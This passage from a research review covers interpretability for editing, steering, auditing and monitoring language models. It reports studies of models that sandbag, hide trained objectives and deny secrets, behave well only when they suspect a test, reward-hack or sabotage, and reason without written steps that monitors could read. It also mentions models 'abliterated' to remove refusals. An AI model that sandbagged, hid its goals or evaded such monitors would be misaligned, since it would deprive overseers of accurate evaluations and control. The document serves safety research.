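ROME left little variation to explain, because it scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, including restricted fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points, although much of the variation was still unexplained.

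This refutes the rule that the best place to change a fact is where tracing finds it. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute, since each layer adds to a running total. Changing any line on a bill likewise changes the total, even if that line was correct.

Despite this result, tracing could still be right about where the information is. It also helped Meng and colleagues choose to edit at the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The experiments covered only short English sentences, models of at most 6 billion parameters and whole layers, so a more detailed map of features or circuits might be a better guide to editing. Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point.

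The finding also weakens a common way of confirming an explanation, in which researchers claim to have located a behaviour and then edit the model there to prove it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) looks for the best possible edit at a given location and finds that edits at randomly chosen locations can work as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for the claimed location until researchers have tried other locations too.

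Later research also compared editing with prompting and fine-tuning, and used harder tests than paraphrases. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Portland should also change its answer about which state the tower is in. Cohen and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that editing methods often missed such consequences, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. Anthropic's *Believe It or Not* (2025) tests whether models treat an implanted fact as they treat real ones, for example when a user challenges it. Editing based on mechanisms and simple prompting both did poorly, but fine-tuning on made-up documents written as if the fact were true often succeeded.

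ROME's formula came from the mechanistic idea that a layer works like a memory, and tracing gave a rough idea of where to apply it. Knowing where a particular fact was located added almost nothing. Anthropic's researchers have since explored training methods that confine a kind of knowledge to parts of a model chosen in advance, so that developers can later remove those parts or switch them off without having to search for the knowledge.

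### What a steering vector does to an activation

ROME changes weights permanently, while steering changes activations as the model runs. A real activation has thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that $h = (2, 1, 0)$, that the vector for some concept is $v = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$, which has length 1, and that the engineer chooses a strength of $\alpha = 5$:

$$h + \alpha v = (2,\ 1,\ 0) + 5\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (2,\ 4,\ 4)$$

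The activation's strength along $v$ is the dot product $h \cdot v$. Steering raises it from 0.6 to 5.6, an increase of exactly $\alpha$. But suppose a later part of the network uses the second number to represent how formal the text is. Steering has also raised that number from 1 to 4, although the engineer did not intend to change the tone. Halving $\alpha$ would reduce this side effect but also halve the intended effect.

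Engineers can choose $v$ in many ways. They can use the difference between two average activations, as in the laptop example, or reuse the weights of a probe or an entry in an SAE's dictionary. They can also train a vector directly by adjusting it until the model tends to write the desired text.

### AxBench and the prompting baseline

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these vectors with prompting and fine-tuning on two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of two layers in each model, they took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the labels of SAE features. They built a training set for each concept from 144 instructions with responses, and half of the responses included the concept.

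To test steering, they gave the model everyday instructions and tried to make it work the concept into its answers. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent text ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A vector that makes the model write about the bridge and ignore the user's question therefore scores zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the best steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. In the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept.

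A second test measured detection, the ability to tell passages that contain the concept from passages that don't. Some passages without the concept used a related word in a different sense. The table gives average scores.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small change to the activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma-2-2B and 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 |
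| LoRA (fine-tunes a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by testing it on the training set | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A method that detects a concept accurately may still steer the model poorly. The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept made detection much better and steering slightly worse.

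Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 scored nearly as well as prompting on the smaller model but not on the larger one. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger. Prompting could pull further ahead as models get better at following instructions, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

LoReFT is hard to classify in this comparison because Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, but it changes activations, and Orgad and colleagues credit interpretability research with inspiring it. Access to activations was clearly useful for LoReFT. Apart from prompting, the methods near the top of the table were trained on examples of the desired responses, whereas those near the bottom mostly reused a direction that researchers had found for another purpose.

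The SAEs scored poorly partly because of their labels, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. An automated system wrote the labels, and it often described single words where a broader concept would have been more accurate. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature to the tags of the posts on which it was active, discarded features that scored poorly on a measure of their influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. The SAEs then steered nearly as well as LoRA, based on AxBench's reference score, but still not as well as prompting.

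This result only partly rehabilitates SAEs. AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well each method can steer towards it, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which the SAE had a promising feature. A developer who needs to control a particular behaviour can't swap it for one that suits the SAE. Their method also needs thousands of human-tagged posts, whereas a major attraction of SAEs was that they don't require labelled examples.

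Jørgensen and Hansen say prompting may seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a method that works. A more important concern is that prompts are unreliable in some situations, such as when a user tries to talk the model out of its instructions. Wu and colleagues tested this in a later paper, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025). Their new way of training steering vectors narrowed the gap with prompting, and when the aim was to keep a concept out of the answers, steering still worked under adversarial prompts that made a written instruction fail. An instruction may also work poorly when mentioning the subject defeats the purpose, as when developers want a model not to think it is being tested.

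*AxBench* also mentions an exception among SAEs. In a 2024 study by Karvonen and others, SAEs offered the best available trade-off between stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code and preserving its other abilities. Both this result and the resistance to adversarial prompts involve suppressing a behavior, which *AxBench*'s main test does not measure.

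### Side effects and surprises

In AxBench, larger steering factors made the model follow instructions less well under every method. In the earlier layers, raising the factor past a certain point also no longer strengthened the concept in the output. An engineer therefore has to look for a factor high enough to bring out the concept and low enough to leave the answer intact, and the right factor varies by concept.

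Changing the strength of a steering vector can change which behaviour it produces, not just how much of it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of these tasks is writing in a negative tone. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task.

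One objection is that Hewitt designed these vectors to have unexpected effects, and that directions from average activations or SAEs might be more natural. Hewitt replies that an average of many activations is also unnatural, and that trained vectors steer better. He accepts that some directions may work linearly. His experiments show that such effects are possible, but not how often they occur by accident. Still, the laptop engineers have reason to test every strength they intend to use, because subtracting a vector might reduce the bias at one strength and do something unrelated at a higher one.

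There is also evidence that vectors built for a practical purpose are unreliable. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model and set off by a particular cue, called the trigger. Anthropic had found that simple probes could detect when models with backdoors were about to misbehave. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used the six questions from that work to build a direction, then tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along it. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model would not know the trigger. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

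Harabor and colleagues studied different models from Anthropic's, so the comparison is inexact, but the result fits the pattern in AxBench, where directions that were good for detection were poor for steering. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A paper could therefore report a good score for preserved abilities, based on single-letter answers, for a model that can no longer write properly.

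The refusal direction gives more reliable control. More than 9,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed this direction so that the model agrees to almost any request. Orgad and colleagues also describe latent adversarial training, in which developers perturb a model's internal representations while training it. Researchers have used this method to remove backdoors. It draws on knowledge of how models represent concepts, but doesn't require finding the backdoor's circuit first.

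### Guiding what a model learns

A model's internals can also help developers during fine-tuning, when the model may pick up habits they did not want. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) does this with vectors that each represent a character trait, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. A second language model writes pairs of instructions for the first, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The trait's vector is the difference between the first model's average activations when it responds under each kind of instruction.

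After fine-tuning on flawed data had made a model more malicious, subtracting the vector reduced the malice but also harmed the model's general abilities. Adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards worked better, leaving the model less malicious and with more of its abilities intact. The added vector already supplies the shift towards malice that the flawed examples would otherwise teach, so training builds less of that shift into the weights. This method uses a single direction and doesn't require an explanation of how the model produces malice.

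Anthropic's *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a rival method that doesn't use activations. It trains a model on examples of cheating in software tests, with prompts that explicitly ask it to cheat, and the model does not learn to cheat without being asked. The prompt serves much the same purpose as the vector, because it accounts for the bad behaviour in the training examples, and it is easier to use. So preventing an unwanted trait is not, by itself, a strong reason to use persona vectors. They have a clearer advantage in screening training data. Chen and colleagues measured how far each training example would push a model along the vector, and found problematic examples that a filter based on a language model had missed.

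Concept ablation, which Google DeepMind's team used as an example of a good proxy task, removes directions during fine-tuning instead of adding them. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They find candidate directions with an SAE or by looking for those along which activations vary most. Someone then reads the texts on which each direction is most active and picks out the ones that represent unwanted concepts. Throughout fine-tuning, the researchers remove each of these from the activation:

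$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

In the three-number example, this gives $(2,\ 0.64,\ -0.48)$, whose strength along $v$ is zero. The model can't use the concept to fit the training examples, so it has to learn something else. In models learning to write insecure code, concept ablation reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions about tenfold without making the models worse at the coding task.

Concept ablation relied partly on a person interpreting individual directions, rather than a circuit, to recognise which ones to remove. The most natural alternative is to fix the training data, so a developer who can add good examples or an inoculation prompt may not need concept ablation.

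OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives an especially clear example of a mechanistic explanation that helps people understand a problem but isn't needed to fix it. The researchers used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad examples. One feature that had grown stronger, which they called the toxic persona, was most active on text from morally dubious characters. Steering towards it made an ordinary model misaligned, and steering away from it made a misaligned model behave better. This helps explain why a narrow kind of bad example has such broad effects, because the fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model had already learned to imitate. Yet fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples, which requires no knowledge of the toxic persona, also restored its good behaviour.

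### A weight edit that turned out to be steering

In autumn 2026, the widely read blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* reported that GPT-6 Astra had made a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, much better at mathematics by editing its weights without training it. The post presented this as the start of a new way to program neural networks. ZhiW's *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026) shows that the edit is a form of steering.

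Astra first read Qwen's answers and confirmed that it often got stuck repeating itself. It then wrote short pairs of texts, with and without repetition, used them to compute a direction that isolates looping, and changed the weights at several places in the model. The effect on an activation has the form

$$h' = h + (s \cdot h)\,v$$

where $v$ is the fixed direction and $s$, which ZhiW calls a sensing vector, determines how strongly to push for a given activation. Training $s$ improved the results further. Basing $v$ on Astra's short artificial texts also worked much better than basing it on Qwen's real answers.

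The formula resembles ROME's in that changing the weights adds a fixed vector whose strength depends on the context. This makes the change more selective than adding the same amount to every activation. Astra diagnosed the problem by reading outputs, a black-box method, and repaired it with a single direction, without needing to know how Qwen gets into a loop.

### Neurons and circuits as handles

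A neuron also has this form. It multiplies one fixed vector by its current activation and adds the result to the running total, so Shone and Dunlap describe it as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. In the second part of their study, they tested whether a model's own neurons could replace tools that people have to train. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of it, and the words its output promotes according to the J-lens.

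The neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered about as well as trained methods. These results are encouraging for a developer who has no labelled examples. But Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons with trained tools, and most trained vectors did much worse than prompting in AxBench, so the results don't show that neurons give better control than a prompt.

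Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The models had backdoors, emergent misalignment, or traits picked up from another model through data that seem unrelated to those traits (subliminal learning). Fine-tuning appeared to reuse functions that neurons already had, which agrees with OpenAI's account of the toxic persona.

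Another comparison concerned unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and individual readable neurons helped to show how. A developer who saw only the lower test scores might think that fine-tuning had solved the problem. Looking inside the model was useful here for checking a repair made by other means.

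Anthropic found that a feature's downstream connections help predict whether steering with it will work. The researchers tested this on ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when they reversed its effect. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed to be about blue, judging by the words they promoted. But one was not specific to blue, either in the texts that activated it or in the later features it influenced. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 different kinds of information about the features and asked it to guess which one in each group would work. The downstream connections, which are part of a circuit explanation, provided useful information that the usual labels did not.

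*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* shows that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The researchers found these neurons by tracing which ones influence the choice of verb, and they didn't need a single direction to represent the whole behaviour. This is direct evidence that a circuit can be used to control a model. But developers rarely need to repair a language model's grammar, and a model might well make agreement mistakes if instructed to, without any changes to its neurons.

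## Do they reveal what behavioural tests miss?

In the CHIVE experiments, tools that read activations did not help anyone predict how a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour, but a researcher can find that out by making the edit and running the model. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the study, had thought the tools might help, and the result lowered his opinion of their usefulness and reliability. But in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, he writes that the study did not test the strongest case for looking inside a model. He expects doing so to help most where people can't easily learn what they need from inputs and outputs.

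Marks gives two examples. In one, a model refrains from harming someone because it suspects a safety test, but doesn't mention the suspicion. Testers could in principle make the scenario more or less realistic and count the harmful actions, but it is hard to stage a convincing opportunity for a model to kill a person. In the other, a model knowingly gives answers whose flaws are too subtle for people to notice. Testers can't count these errors, but a tool that reads activations might detect the model's knowledge that an answer is wrong.

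Marks says he chose these settings to be very "unfair" to behavioural methods, but they also make it hard to check an interpretability tool. Testers who could stage the realistic scenario would see what the model does in it and have less need to read its suspicions. Without that scenario, they can't confirm that a reading of "suspicion" explains the model's good behaviour. Flaws in answers are sometimes easier to check, because an expert who would never have found a mistake may be able to confirm it once a tool points to the right line.

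Anthropic's researchers face this problem in their system cards, the company's reports on new models. They may use internal readings to support a claim such as "the model thought it was legitimate to bypass a permission". This is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the permission had it thought that doing so was illegitimate, which the reading doesn't test. Researchers also often take readings after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception may differ from an intention to deceive. Most of these case studies don't show what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone. But investigators can focus on unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than the average reading in CHIVE.

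Researchers have two partial solutions. They can change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or they can train a secret into a model and ask people who don't know the secret to find it.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability. The main experiment used 100 artificial scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically in its own interest, for example by deleting evidence before a compliance check. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of them, but in more than 80% of its responses it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained its low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

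The researchers collected 14 directions in the activations that they thought might represent or support this awareness. Ten were SAE features, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content" that had become more active on such scenarios during training. They computed the other four from pairs of sentences. For example, they took the model's activation at the end of a sentence saying the Assistant is being tested, and subtracted its activation at the end of a sentence saying the Assistant is having a conversation. They then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token.

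| Model and intervention | Misaligned actions in the 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered along ten random SAE features | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered away from the 14 test-related directions | 0–5% for most, 8–9% at most |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (an earlier model), no steering | About 11% |

Steering the model away from any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Its rate of misaligned actions stayed at 0% for some directions and rose to about 8% for the one with the largest effect. Short accounts of the audit tend to give only the 8% result.

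The effect also depended on the scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned being tested and never misbehaved. With steering, it misbehaved in a few per cent of them (one or a few of the 50), while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. In a set about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in only 10% of its responses and never misbehaved, with or without steering.

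The researchers also steered the model during longer conversations in which an AI auditor played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Steering along several directions increased the behaviour that the auditor judged concerning. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading situations, and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. In one conversation about a mine, steering the model away from "fake or suspicious content" led it to keep production going after it learned that toxic runoff was poisoning villagers. Without steering, it identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part.

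### Hidden misbehaviour or a side effect of steering?

The 8–9% may be behaviour that the model had been hiding, or steering may have caused it. A strong enough push on the activations can garble a model's output, and a milder one might weaken its judgement while leaving its sentences fluent. As a control, the researchers also steered the model with random features. This never produced a misaligned action, so the effect does not come from just any disturbance. The control is better for the SAE features than for the directions based on sentence pairs, because the researchers gave all the SAE features the same length but did not standardise the lengths of the sentence-pair directions.

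A direction may also represent more than its label suggests. If a direction mixes "this is a test" with "behave ethically", subtracting it would also reduce the model's ethical behaviour. Anthropic couldn't rule this out but considered it less likely, because the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the texts that activate the SAE features don't seem to be about ethics.

One of the published transcripts can support either view. The model plays an assistant that has been leaking a company's techniques to students and can delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. Unsteered, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered against its representation of the difference between testing and conversation, it did its routine work and deleted the files. This suggests that an unspoken suspicion of being tested had contributed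 to the refusal. But the steered model did not discuss whether to delete the files, which is unusual for unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios. The researchers acknowledge that steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

To find out whether these representations matter without steering, the researchers had an earlier version of the model, which occasionally misbehaved, respond ten times to each of the 100 scenarios. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, they checked whether four of the SAE features could distinguish good behaviour from bad. The features did only slightly better than chance, so whatever they represent explains a small part of why the model behaved well in one response and badly in another.

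Anthropic also found signs of unspoken suspicion without using activations. At each step a model assigns a score to every possible next token. Researchers can exaggerate what changed between an old model and a new one by computing

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

where $\ell$ stands for these scores. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the new model, and with $\alpha = 1$ the differences count double. In one scenario Sonnet 4.5 took the situation at face value, while the version amplified against Sonnet 4 remarked that the scenario seemed designed to put pressure on it. The suspicion had therefore left a trace in the output scores that the normal text did not show. This method can exaggerate too. The amplified model also became blunter, and sometimes answered mistaken users by offering them "a reality check".

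These results are good evidence that representations related to testing account for some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in some scenarios. They don't measure how often the model would misbehave outside tests. The researchers chose the steering strength by hand to make the effects as visible as possible without garbling the text, so a different choice could have given a different percentage. Suppressing one direction is also not the same as making the model believe the situation is real. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on its awareness of tests. The company does not think this has to involve strategic deception, since noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. It still wants more realistic tests, because even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived scenarios would not be enough to trust it in real ones.

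Even without an accurate rate, the audit was useful because it gave developers another reason to doubt the score of 0%, beyond the model's earlier remarks about tests. The steering added evidence that the model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, including in a case where it had not mentioned a test. Anthropic's researchers obtained this evidence without yet understanding the mechanism.

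### Planting secrets for auditors to find

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden property into a model and see whether auditors can discover it. The researchers know the right answer, but a planted property may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Some of the methods that worked were text searches of the training data, so the number of successful teams does not show how much examining the model's internals helped.

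Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared black-box and white-box methods directly. They trained three kinds of model that use a secret but deny knowing it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
- One follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, for example to reply in three sentences, and won't reveal what the instruction says.
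- One answers personal questions as if it knew the user's gender, but claims not to know it.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It had to guess the secret from a single exchange with the model hiding it and the output of one tool. It got one guess if the secret was a word or a gender, and five if it was an instruction.

The researchers first used ordinary questions, where the secret affects the answer. SAEs and the logit lens, a tool that converts a middle layer's activations into likely next words, improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same tools gave no such benefit on the original model, except that this model could already decode some of the encoded instructions, so the useful information came mostly from what the secret-keepers had learned.

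When the researchers instead asked directly for the secret, black-box methods did much better. These methods supplied the first words of an answer, or had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. With them, the auditor identified the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. White-box tools also improved on reading the exchange alone, but by less. No method worked well at first for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

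Cywiński and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. A model can refuse to reveal a secret without representing it in its activations, and then a white-box tool has nothing to find. Auditors should therefore read activations while the model does a task that requires the secret.

They also found a mistake in an earlier draft of their paper. They had trained the models that hid a word or the user's gender on few examples, nearly all about the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made white-box methods look unrealistically effective at finding the word. In the final version, the researchers added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data. Researchers who test interpretability tools on specially trained models need to check for this problem, because a company's model that acquires a secret during months of varied training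 may not have such an obvious bias in its activations.

Even the corrected experiment doesn't provide a good example of a secret that behavioural tests can't find. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or capable model might discover these secrets in a longer conversation without any special tools.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praising the work of Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. The researchers trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

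An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and in most conditions had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The researchers did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool. The table gives some of the average success rates.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
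| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a supplied beginning of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper wrote many varied prompts and returned all the model's responses to the investigator. Without the helper, these methods were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator could have the model continue plain text, it never did.

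White-box tools helped with some models. With models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With models that had learned from demonstrations, the average barely changed. With models that had received the stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Black-box tools also did poorly on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. No tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points there, and nine of the twelve lowered the success rate.

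Which tools helped depended on the behaviour. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. An SAE raised this to 8 by drawing attention to features about AI governance, and an activation oracle raised it to 14. Two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15. No white-box tool helped the investigator discover the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. But when the models wrote the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and this led the investigator to discover the favouritism in 15 and 14 of 16 runs on two of the models.

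An auditor also has to judge which clues to pursue and how. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The SAE found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good lead, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The steering tool produced false leads that wasted the investigator's time, because models steered towards honesty often confessed to things they hadn't been trained to do.

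*AuditBench* is the broadest comparison so far, and it favours black-box methods, but there are reasons not to generalise too far from it. The best black-box tools had a helper that searched through many situations, while the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle used activations from 50 generic prompts. A hidden sympathy for Russia may not be active while a model answers a generic question, so those tools might do better with prompts as varied as the helper's. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect that more capable investigators may make better use of tools. And because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark doesn't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none.

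A more fundamental limitation is that all the behaviours show up in what the models write, at least in the right situation. This makes them a fair test of auditors but not of Marks's argument, which is about cases where the right situation is hard to create or the problem is hard to see. The same limitation applies to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing.

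White-box methods have a clearer advantage when auditors also have a copy of the model from before the suspicious training. Shone and Dunlap's comparison of individual neurons before and after fine-tuning is one example. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another, in which an AI agent that compared activations from the two versions identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. They caution that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A harmful tendency that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out.

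### Looking for a known problem

In those games the auditors had to work out what was wrong. Monitoring for one known problem, such as deception or a request for help with a crime, is easier. Probes suit this task because developers can collect examples in advance. Monitoring doesn't require a mechanistic explanation, or even an SAE, since plain probes generalised better in Google DeepMind's tests.

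The text alone is often enough to recognise a concept. In AxBench, a language model that read the passages did this nearly as well as a probe. A probe should have a larger advantage when a model's activations contain something that its text does not. Anthropic's probes for models with backdoors are an encouraging example.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners tested a harder case, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, for instance so that developers underestimate how dangerous it is. Sandbagging fits Marks's argument better than the secrets in *AuditBench* do, because a sandbagging model's wrong answer can look just like one from a model that doesn't know the right answer. The researchers could check the auditors' conclusions because they had trained the sandbagging models to perform as well as they could when given a password.

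In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which were sandbagging, and tried to make another team misjudge them. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying deception probes. They classified only one model correctly, while calling all five harmless would have been right for three. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging.

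The probes did considerably better than the text-based methods. They correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models on many tasks. But they also raised false alarms about models with odd but harmless habits, and the auditors found the scores hard to interpret and calibrate. When the evidence conflicted, the auditors relied too much on the transcripts. After the game, the researchers found some promise in SAEs and in probes trained specifically to detect sandbagging, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging.

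Fine-tuning worked better than any of the monitoring methods. In a second round, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test restored both sandbagging models' full performance on that test. The auditors identified the sandbagging model they had missed, which brought them to two correct answers out of five. The other three were still wrong, partly because the same training sometimes improved harmless models too. These errors matter less to a developer who wants to know how capable a model is, since the training removes sandbagging whether or not anyone has detected it. The method works without any knowledge of how a model sandbags, although it requires permission to change the weights.

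The game had only one team of auditors, and its models had been trained to sandbag out of habit, without having to reason about it. A model that chose to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, or might resist the extra training. The game is therefore weak evidence about how often probes would succeed in practice. It is still good evidence that a probe can detect something the text doesn't show and yet be hard to trust.

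False alarms are an even bigger problem for a monitor that watches every conversation. Suppose, as an invented example, that a probe catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one answer in a thousand is deceptive. Out of 100,000 answers, it would flag 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. Such a probe could still be useful for choosing which answers a person or a monitor that uses more compute should examine, but an alarm would not prove that a model lied.

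### When models write down less of their reasoning

Text was a strong baseline in many of these comparisons partly because current models put much of their reasoning into words, but it may become a weaker one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

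One of these properties is that a model has to write out its steps to solve a hard problem. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at controlling the content of their written reasoning when told to, although they have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

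*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) found that models reason better without written steps if they are better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's design also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can give it more control over its written reasoning, as can training on text from other models. The ability to reason without written steps and the ability to control written reasoning are both imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI's researchers expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. Lindsey concludes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that read activations has become more urgent.

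This shifts the comparison in favour of white-box methods without making them more accurate. If a monitor that reads text catches fewer problems next year, an equally accurate probe will add more to it than it does today. Researchers will also find it harder to tell whether the probe is right, because they often check internal readings against what the model wrote. Some black-box methods don't depend on written reasoning, though. Testers can still edit a prompt and count what the model does, as CHIVE does, even if the model explains nothing.

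Anthropic's J-lens is one attempt to read information inside a model that doesn't appear in its output. The logit lens treats a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer, which works poorly when the later layers would have transformed it. The J-lens accounts for those layers with an averaged linear map. The words it produces might include "test" or "fake" even when the model's response contains neither.

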